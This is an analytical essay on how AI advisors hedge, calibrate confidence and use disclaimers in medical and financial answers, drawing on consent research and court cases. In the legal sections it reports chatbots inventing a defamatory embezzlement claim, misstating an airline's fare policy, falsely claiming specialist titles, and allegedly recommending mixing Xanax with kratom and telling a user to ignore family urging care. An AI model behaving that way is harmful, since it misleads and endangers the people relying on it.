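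These averages combine easy and hard tests. A patient who ticks "true" beside "this drug may cause bleeding" may be unable to name any risk unprompted. A more pessimistic review of 14 studies, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), concluded that only a small minority of patients understood risks and side effects. Both reviews suggest that a signed consent form is poor evidence that the patient understood it.

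Shortening consent forms has had mixed results. Flory and Emanuel (2004), in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research*, found that improved forms significantly raised understanding in 6 of 15 trials. Videos and other multimedia did so in 3 of 12, and longer conversations in 3 of 5. Grady and colleagues (2017) later compared a concise form with a standard one among more than 4,000 people joining an HIV trial, and both groups understood the study about equally well. This is still a good reason to use the concise form, because people learned the same amount with less effort.

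Another approach is teach-back, in which patients explain the information in their own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes. Fink and colleagues (2010) tested a version of this, called repeat back, with 575 surgical patients. Average scores on a comprehension test were 71.4% with repeat back and 68.2% without it. The difference is real but small. Patients in both groups had already used a computerized consent program, which may have left less room for improvement.

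Decision aids, which are booklets, videos or interactive tools for a specific decision, have produced larger gains. They set out the options, give the chances of each outcome and help people consider which outcomes matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024) reviewed 209 studies with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. People were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

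That last result is the best evidence here that information can improve decisions, because it doesn't depend on one treatment being right for everyone. Two patients can read the same figures and reasonably choose differently if one dreads surgery and the other dreads years of pain.

An AI advisor could offer much of what a decision aid does, including follow-up questions and a comparison of the options. But experts prepare a decision aid for one decision and check its figures before anyone uses it. An advisor that writes a new comparison for each user could present wrong figures just as clearly. For risky decisions, the advisor could also use teach-back by asking, for example, "What would you do if you noticed black stools?" Few people would tolerate such questions about minor decisions.

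### What people hear in "common" and "rare"

Patients take "common" and "rare" to mean much higher risks than the European scale for side effects assigns them. The scale defines "common" as 1% to just under 10% and "rare" as 0.01% to just under 0.1%. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave 120 people taking cholesterol-lowering statins either a word from the scale or a figure, and asked them to estimate the chance of a side effect.

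| Side effect | Term on the scale | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | Common | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | Rare | 18% | 2.1% |

Words led people to far higher estimates than figures did in both cases, and gave them a more negative view of the medicine. But even with figures, the average estimate of 2.1% was more than 20 times the highest rate that counts as "rare". A few very high guesses can raise averages like these, so the typical patient may have been closer to the truth.

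In *Combined verbal and numerical expressions increase perceived risk of medicine side-effects*, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) found that people gave higher risk estimates when a number was paired with a verbal description than when they saw the number alone. Pighin and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, found that people also judge a chance to be larger when it is written as "1 in" some number, such as 1 in 200, than when the same chance is written another way, such as 5 in 1,000.

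These results weaken the case for giving "probably" a fixed meaning for AI advisors, because users would still interpret the word in their own way. "I'd put this at about 70%" would be clearer, if the advisor has grounds for the number. When comparing the risks of two side effects, the advisor should use the same denominator for both, such as 12 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000.

### When the warning causes the symptom

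Telling people about a side effect can make them more likely to experience it, which is called the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect. Mondaini and colleagues (2007) studied 120 men who took finasteride for an enlarged prostate, and told only some of them that the drug could cause sexual problems. After a year, 43.6% of the men who had been told reported such problems, compared with 15.3% of the others. Some of the difference may be because men who knew about the side effect were more likely to mention it or blame the drug for it.

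A similar difference appeared by accident in a trial of aspirin and another drug for unstable angina, a heart condition. The consent forms at two of the three centers mentioned stomach irritation. Myers, Cairns and Singer (1987) reported that about six times as many patients dropped out because of minor stomach symptoms at those two centers as at the third. The trial did not assign the forms at random, so other differences between the centers may have contributed.

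Expectation can cause symptoms even when a tablet contains no drug. Howard and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects, and had them spend some months on statins, some on placebo and some without tablets. Their symptoms averaged 16.3 out of 100 on statins, 15.4 on placebo and 8.0 without tablets. After seeing their own results, half of them went back to statins. A chart of their own symptoms probably persuaded more of them than a general statement that side effects are often imagined would have.

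These findings give only weak support to therapeutic privilege, the exception for information that would itself harm the patient, because most nocebo symptoms are mild and a patient who does not know about a dangerous side effect may not recognize it in time. Rewording a warning does less damage to the patient's right to know than withholding it. O'Connor, Pennie and Dales (1996) told some people what share of flu vaccine recipients have side effects, and told others what share have none. The second group later reported fewer side effects, although the figures were equivalent.

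An AI advisor could use both kinds of figure, and separate the symptoms that call for action from those that don't. It might tell someone starting a new tablet, "About 95 in 100 people don't get an upset stomach from this, and for the 5 who do it usually passes. Black stools can mean bleeding, so if you see them, stop taking it and call a doctor the same day." Not mentioning the upset stomach might spare a few people discomfort, but someone could die if the advisor didn't mention the black stools.

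## How AI systems hedge and how users respond

Writers of filings, fund advertisements and drug leaflets have to choose one warning for many readers. An AI advisor writes a new answer each time, so it could warn users only where they need it. One study found that medical disclaimers had almost vanished by 2025, while another found that 97% of medical answers told the user to consult a professional. These results are compatible because the researchers counted different kinds of sentence.

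### Disclaimers fell while referrals stayed common

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou took 500 health questions that people often search for online and sent each one three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only statements about the model's own status, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

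The researchers ran all the tests in early 2025, so the years refer to when the models were released. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and averages rates that varied widely by topic. That model added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety, so even before the decline, someone who asked it whether two drugs were safe together would almost never have seen one.

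The team also sent the models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of these answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, while the other three 2025 models added almost none. A simple average of the four is about 10%, which would mean that the share roughly halved.

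*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 on 227 questions from real patients. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms got worse. The study rated disclaimers and referrals on one scale and recorded only the strongest statement in each answer. "I'm not a doctor, so please see one" therefore counted only as a referral, and the results don't show how many answers contained a disclaimer.

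Both studies tested Grok 3, a model from xAI. None of its answers to the 500 search questions included a disclaimer, but 89% of its answers to the patients' questions contained an explicit or urgent referral.

The referrals in the second study also varied with the patient's symptoms. A doctor and a psychologist rated 34% of the questions as low urgency, but those questions received only 7% of the urgent referrals. Users could therefore take "Go to the emergency department" as some indication of how serious their symptoms might be. Reis did not check whether the medical advice was correct, so it is unclear whether referrals also help users spot wrong answers.

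The November 2026 audit *Curbside Chatbots* found the same pattern, with referrals in 85% of mental health answers and disclaimers in 11%. The referral figure may be somewhat high, because a language model counted the referrals. In a sample that people also checked, the model found referrals in 85% of answers, while people found them in 74%.

The models also varied widely around the 11% average. Of the 41 models, 21 included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. The audit found no clear trend across model generations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave patients a disclaimer 31% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, only 1%, but xAI's recent Grok 4.6 gave one 40% of the time.

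### Doctors and patients get different answers

The audit presented each case as a clinician's note, a message from a relative and a message from the patient. Models referred clinicians to a professional in 66% of answers and gave them a disclaimer in 6%. In answers to relatives and patients, referrals rose to 95% and disclaimers to 14%. Some difference makes sense, since clinicians have less need of a referral.

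But patients also received less information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked only what they would recommend, models suggested the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the share rose to 79%.

Maree Whitaker's surgeon made a similar mistake when he did not mention a risk because she had not asked exactly the right question. A patient with binge-eating disorder would still need a prescription for the drug, so a doctor could supply the missing information, but a patient who has never heard of the drug cannot ask about it.

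Some of the models' cautions were specific and useful. Benzodiazepines are sedatives that can cause dependence. Of 541 answers that mentioned one for generalized anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, advised taking it for only a limited time, or said it was not a first choice. None of these cautions counts as a disclaimer, so a regulator who measured only disclaimers would miss them.

If professionals get fewer warnings, other users might claim to be professionals. Sadi and colleagues tested whether such claims affect warnings, using 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Five models included safety warnings about as often for people who claimed to be doctors or researchers as for others. This result does not contradict the audit's finding about referrals, because it concerns warnings about a danger, which a doctor may need as much as anyone.

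### How researchers measure the calibration of words

Researchers measure calibration by comparing confidence with accuracy, so they must first turn an answer's wording into a number. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* collected ratings of 10,000 sentences and used them to train a small program that predicts how confident a sentence sounds to people. The program could then score the confidence of any answer from its wording.

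Suppose an AI advisor answers 1,000 questions using three levels of confidence. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Wording | Confidence readers hear | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 90% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| "Probably" | 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| "Might" | 40% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The advisor sounds too confident when it says "probably" and too doubtful when it says "might". The expected calibration error, which would be zero for a perfectly calibrated advisor, averages the gaps between how confident the advisor sounds and how often it is right, giving more weight to wording it uses more often. Here the error is (600 × 5 + 300 × 10 + 100 × 10) / 1,000, or 7 percentage points.

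An advisor could achieve a low error without useful hedges by stating its average accuracy in every answer. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which measures how often a randomly chosen correct answer has more confident wording than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The result is 0.5 if wording is unrelated to accuracy and 1 if every correct answer is worded more confidently than every wrong one. The advisor in the table scores about 0.68.

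Real models often do worse. On a set of hard factual questions, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.62 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers simply asked the question. The figure was 0.56 among the five openly available models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026.

An instruction to hedge when unsure helped some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose to 0.82, and its calibration error fell from 54 percentage points to 20. GPT-5's score rose only to 0.53, and its calibration error stayed at 47 points. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge more when its repeated answers to a question disagreed. On a second set of questions, its score rose from 0.50 to 0.73 without any special instruction. Poor hedging therefore depends partly on how providers train and instruct their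 models, which a legal duty could influence.

Default hedging often fails to tell users what the model has assumed. Sadi and colleagues asked models questions with missing references, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", which a model can answer only by guessing who the chief is. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, they pointed out the missing information or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 answers. "I'm assuming you mean Geronimo" would have been more useful than "probably" because the user could have corrected the guess.

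Hedges can also lead readers to doubt correct answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes how researchers repeatedly asked the model DeepSeek-V3.1 how to bring on a sneeze. The model gave the correct answer, looking into sunlight, every time, but it added phrases such as "I think" and "not completely confident".

### Whether "probably" means the same thing twice

If a model used "probably" differently from people but consistently, its provider could work out what the word meant and tell users. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

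Researchers estimated a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. If two of ten new answers contradicted the original claim, they put the model's confidence in that claim at 80%. They then averaged the confidence scores of claims with the same hedge. If claims marked "probably" averaged 75%, they took "probably" to mean 75% confidence for that model on that type of question.

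The averages were fairly accurate on new questions of the same type, with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. On a different type of question, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. It rose from 11 to 26 for GPT-5, but only from 8 to 12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A provider that worked out the meaning of "probably" from trivia questions could therefore be badly wrong about what it means in answers about drug doses. It would need separate measurements for medicine and finance, and perhaps for narrower subjects within them. The models also used many hedges for nearly the same level of confidence, so a user should not infer much from whether a model says "likely" or "probably".

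An advisor could use hedging words with perfect consistency and still be wrong. If confidence is measured by how often a model repeats an answer, a model that gives the same wrong dose ten times out of ten has 100% confidence. Regulators would have to compare hedges with correct answers as well as with the model's own consistency.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests a different skill, putting a known probability into words. The researchers gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods, cancer and severe drug reactions. For each estimate, the models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

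GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and it always used the same phrase for the same numbers. But it scored only 0.37 on the certainty of the estimates, and no model scored above 0.40.

The strength of the evidence behind a risk estimate matters to anyone weighing a treatment. "About 20% of patients get this side effect" could come from a trial of 50,000 people or 15. An advisor with GPT-5.4's results might describe the 20% correctly but fail to convey that the estimate from the smaller trial was very uncertain.

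However, the test may exaggerate the weakness. Even the least certain lists had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might call all of them fairly certain. The scoring also penalized models for leaving some of the seven phrases unused. Scoring the answers by the spread of the estimates instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

### Whether hedges help users catch mistakes

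Early experiments suggested that better wording could help. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with users' confidence in its answers, and found that users generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. According to a co-author's summary, *Have you ever noticed that ChatGPT speaks like a know-it-all?*, the gap shrank considerably when the researchers had the model add language that matched its uncertainty.

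Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked people medical questions and showed some of them answers from an invented AI search engine. Some answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and others with impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but". People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers.

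The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This does not prove that first-person wording works better, but it plausibly might. Users could take "It's not clear" to mean that doctors disagree, in which case looking elsewhere may not help, whereas "I'm not sure" means that this particular source may be wrong and another might know.

Hedges can also make people more cautious without helping them judge which answers are right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers overall but did not make them more accurate. It also describes a study in which people accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about.

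The effect of hedging depends heavily on which answers are hedged. Suppose a hedge makes users reject 25 more of every 100 answers it is attached to, and an advisor gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If the advisor hedges everything, users reject 225 more right answers and avoid 25 wrong ones. If it hedges 15% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, they reject about 34 more right answers and avoid about 18 wrong ones. Selective hedging prevents fewer mistakes, but users reject only about two more right answers for each wrong one they avoid, compared with nine when everything is hedged.

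Even well-placed hedges can make people less careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. When the display marked individual words or word fragments, people agreed with the AI more often but got no better at detecting its errors. When it marked relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

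A legal duty to hedge would help users more if each hedge also included something they could check, such as the maximum dose on the packet.

People also tend to admit doubt less often when an AI answer is available. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer questions they were unsure about. Without AI advice, they declined 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. Those who could consult an AI declined much less often in both studies. The effect persisted when the researchers paid for accuracy and when the advice was wrong.

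### Whether a standing disclaimer changes anything

Chatbots often display a permanent line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this line with a much more thorough warning in an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the line. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example conversation, and had to wait five seconds on each before rating its importance. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

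The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about general risks. But people who read the cards felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. They averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for those who saw only the line, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The effect also depended on how much people already knew about AI. Those who did better on a two-question test felt more confident about these decisions after reading the cards, while those who did worse lost more trust but gained no confidence. A warning can therefore make users who know little about AI wary without helping them decide what to do.

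Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of warning, so it cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether participants could tell good answers from bad ones, so the fall in trust is not necessarily an improvement. For example, someone who stops trusting an advisor's correct warning about a drug interaction is worse off.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a small survey of 52 people, who read short passages about finance, health and AI, some without a disclaimer, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 when the disclaimer was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, and placement made no significant difference. Because people reported being influenced by a disclaimer even when there was none, their ratings are not reliable evidence of its effect. Some respondents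 said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and increased their confidence in it, which larger experiments should test.

Other research is also divided. Reis cites one study in which disclaimers alone may have had little effect on users, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer from a voice assistant were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. A spoken warning is harder to skip than a line at the bottom of a screen, which may explain some of the difference.

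### The case for fewer disclaimers

AI providers discourage unnecessary caveats in the rules they publish for their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic treats needless caveats as a failure of excessive caution, but also asks the models to be calibrated and open about their confidence. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks for brief disclaimers on medical, legal and financial topics and a referral where appropriate.

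The same version of the Model Spec ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that followed this ranking would have reason to hedge only when it was likely to be wrong, so its hedges would be informative. OpenAI also preferred conversational wording to percentages by default, although patients judge risks more accurately from figures than from words such as "common". Such rules describe what a company wants its models to do, but the calibration studies show that models can fall far short.

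The decline in disclaimers may therefore be partly deliberate, and there is a good argument for dropping them. A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help users identify the wrong ones. Removing it shortens the answer and leaves room for a specific warning, such as the one about dependence on benzodiazepines. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so users have less need for a general warning. In the tests on medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64.

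They nevertheless consider the decline dangerous. They argue that even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional medical advice and that users may mistake a fluent answer for advice a doctor has approved. They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case and the risk of misunderstanding.

Their concern about false impressions is reasonable, but a single notice when someone first asks a health question could correct that impression without being repeated in every answer. The part of their proposal that adapts to the case is more promising, because it could tell users when to be more careful. Newer models are more accurate and include fewer disclaimers, but this correlation does not settle the dispute, because companies could have removed the disclaimers for other reasons, such as making their products more pleasant to use.

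Better accuracy can also make users less vigilant. Suppose an older advisor gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a wary user checks a quarter of all answers at random. The user will catch about 50 errors and miss 150. If a newer advisor gets 50 wrong but the user checks only one answer in fifty, the user will catch about one error and miss 49. The user is much safer with the newer advisor, which supports the case for fewer disclaimers, but catches almost none of the errors it still makes.

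Hedges that appeared more often on wrong answers would show this user which answers to check, whereas restoring a disclaimer to all 1,000 would not.

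## Whether a disclaimer protects the provider of an AI advisor

A notice that any answer might be wrong does little for users, but providers have good reason to keep it if it helps them win lawsuits. Courts have decided only a few cases about false statements by chatbots, and most concern damaged reputations or misleading business practices, not advice about money or health.

### Walters and Moffatt

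In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company before trial.

*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds for the decision. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. OpenAI's warnings supported the first two grounds. The judge counted the warnings, along with the company's efforts to reduce errors, as evidence that OpenAI had not knowingly or recklessly spread a falsehood.

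Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he sat on the foundation's board, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Someone using a chatbot for the first time would have had much less reason to doubt it.

He had also received warnings about this particular answer. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the judge as observing that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. These messages resemble "I haven't opened your contract" in the annuity example. They gave him a reason to distrust this summary, whereas OpenAI's general notice would have accompanied a correct summary too.

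The judge relied on both kinds of warning, so the case does not establish that the general notice alone would have been enough. Goldman points out that if such notices alone defeat liability, little is left to litigate about false statements by chatbots.

Air Canada lost a much smaller case in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot had suggested that customers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare after traveling. The airline's policy, which appeared on another page of its site, did not allow this. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation.

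Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*. The tribunal rejected this argument and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The airline mentioned its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

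The two decisions are compatible. Riehl doubted what he read and lost nothing, while Moffatt believed the chatbot and paid too much for a ticket. Air Canada was also the best authority on its own fares. The tribunal did not consider what a warning about chatbot errors would have done, but it decided that correct information elsewhere was not enough. The chatbot's answer linked to the policy page, much like a referral, but nothing in the answer suggested that Moffatt needed to check that page.

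Someone suing over an AI advisor's bad advice would usually have believed the advice and acted on it, as Moffatt did. But that person would have had a chance to read the warning, unlike Walters, who was not part of the conversation, so the provider could argue that relying on the answer was unreasonable. This argument would be stronger against a pharmacist who copied a dose without checking it than against a patient who had no other source.

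### What courts have decided since

Google relied on *Walters* to defend against a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who alleges that its AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued that its warnings made it unreasonable to believe the output. In July 2026 the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read the accusations had also seen them.

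Adams noted that the Georgia judge had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck also says he alerted Google before it produced the 22 statements in dispute, which would make it harder to treat them as unforeseen errors. But at this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable. Adams even accepted, for now, the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google may still win, and its warnings may help.

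The ruling shows a practical difference between chatbot notices and the cautions in company filings. A company's forecast and its caution often appear in the same document, so a judge can compare them at the start of a case. A chatbot's on-screen notice can change from month to month or differ between the app and the website, so someone may have to reconstruct what the user saw. Uncertainty stated in the answer appears in the transcript, which gives providers a legal reason to prefer it to a notice at the bottom of the screen.

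German courts have been less sympathetic to providers. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over AI summaries that wrongly linked publishers to subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they contained claims that appeared nowhere in the linked pages. The court also rejected the argument that users had a duty to check.

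Accounts of the ruling differ on whether Google had warned users. Vetrugno says the summary carried no visible warning, while ASIS International reports that the court rejected as insufficient a disclaimer telling users to verify the information. The judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2026) describes a heading that means "AI overview", which tells readers what produced the text but not how reliable it is. If the summary had no other warning, the ruling does not settle whether a clear one would have protected Google. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

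In another German case, a cosmetic clinic's chatbot used specialist titles for the clinic's two managing directors, both doctors. The appeals court in Hamm ordered the clinic to stop using titles such as "specialist in aesthetic medicine". It treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. The decision was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)). This ruling is the closest of these to medicine, but it concerns the doctors' credentials, not treatment advice.

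### Pending suits over medical advice

No court appears to have ruled on whether a warning protects a provider whose chatbot gave harmful medical or financial advice. Several people have sued over medical advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a complaint by the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student. They allege that on the day he overdosed, ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug.

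*Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in California in July 2026, could test how much referring a user to a physician protects the provider. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT first told the user to see a physician, but later stopped doing so, suggested specific drugs, and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get care. He had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and nearly died.

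If he proves this, the early referral should count for little. Most people would give more weight to a prediction about their own symptoms, such as "you will recover with time," than to general advice such as "see a physician." A judge who only counted the warnings in the transcript could miss that later answers contradicted them.

The suit also treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. That could make a disclaimer less useful, because US product liability law generally does not accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. A manufacturer that could cheaply put a guard on a saw cannot print "keep fingers away from blade" on it instead. The user in *Winters* could argue that OpenAI should have built a system that kept telling him to get help.

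In the English case *Hedley Byrne* (1963), the House of Lords held that someone who takes responsibility for advice can be liable for financial loss caused by giving it carelessly. But the bank in that case won because it had given its opinion of a customer's finances "without responsibility". In 1989 the same court refused to let a surveyor use a similar disclaimer against an ordinary home buyer, because a statute had since required such notices to be reasonable.

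In *When AI Lies*, Blomfield considers it unresolved whether providers' disclaimers will be effective when their systems effectively work as advisers. The surveyor's case suggests the answer could depend on the user. A company with its own lawyers can be expected to get a second opinion more readily than someone deciding whether to cash in a pension. UK consumer law leaves even less room for disclaimers about physical injuries, because a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for negligently causing a consumer's death or injury.

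### When companies overstate what their AI can do

Regulators have acted against some companies for expressing too much confidence in their AI systems. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

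For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to define any such measure in its marketing and explain how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces must also tell customers about the kinds of data and models behind its products, the products' known limitations, and misuses that could make errors more likely.

It matters a great deal whether the error rate is defined per summary or per statement. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day, each with 20 statements about a patient. The hospital can expect one severe error every 100 days if the rate is 1 per 100,000 summaries, but one every five days if it is 1 per 100,000 statements.

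The method matters just as much, because very low error rates are hard to establish. If a company tested 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the true rate could still easily be 1 in 5,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

Defined terms are also easier for a court to enforce. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit by investors against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. The court let the investors sue over statements that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not over statements that they were "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. A provider that defined "probably" as 60 to 80% confidence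 would likewise be making a testable claim.

Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because courts are less likely to hold them to a precise definition. This is sensible legal advice, but it encourages the vagueness that makes hedges hard to check. A law that punished only inaccurate definitions would give providers a reason not to define "probably" at all.

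The SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims in March 2024. It found that the investment adviser Delphia had claimed its AI used clients' data to gain an investing advantage, an ability Delphia had not developed. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) reports that another adviser, Global Predictions, had made performance claims about its AI that it could not substantiate. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC censured both firms and ordered them to stop violating the law, but did not require them to publish how often their systems were wrong.

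In the Global Predictions case, the SEC also objected to a disclaimer in the firm's client contract that improperly purported to limit the firm's liability. Securities lawyers call this a "hedge clause", although it concerns the firm's liability, not its confidence in any particular forecast. An AI advisor registered as an investment adviser would face the same restriction, so its provider could not use the terms of service to escape its fiduciary duty.

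DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order the FTC finalized in early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that the service performs like a real lawyer.

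That notice would have been more useful before customers relied on the service. Someone who used DoNotPay to write a contract in 2022 might learn from the notice that a lawyer should review the contract, but not which clause was defective.

### Laws that require disclaimers or limit their effect

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and remain visible throughout an online chat. No notice is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

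This exemption makes the notice more informative. Suppose 4% of unreviewed messages and 2% of reviewed ones contain an error. If clinics always leave the notice off reviewed messages, a message with the notice is twice as likely to be wrong as one without it. But the notice does not help a patient judge which of two unreviewed messages is more likely to be wrong, and the law does not cover general-purpose chatbots that people consult at home.

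AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, bans companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. This could help users who would otherwise believe a chatbot's false credentials. But an AI advisor could comply with the law and still state a wrong dose without expressing any uncertainty.

Utah requires companies that supply mental health chatbots to disclose at several points that users are talking to AI, according to Pao and colleagues. Repeating the disclosure may help people who form an attachment to a chatbot over many weeks, but it does not help them judge what the chatbot says about their medication.

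A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, would make a chatbot's operator liable for substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice of certain professions if a person gave it. The operator would have to tell users that they were talking to AI, but could not avoid liability just by telling them.

This would remove one reason to rely on boilerplate. But the bill would not protect an operator whose chatbot gave a careful, well-hedged answer that still counted as unlicensed practice. An operator unsure which answers counted might block all medical questions, including those its chatbot usually answers well.

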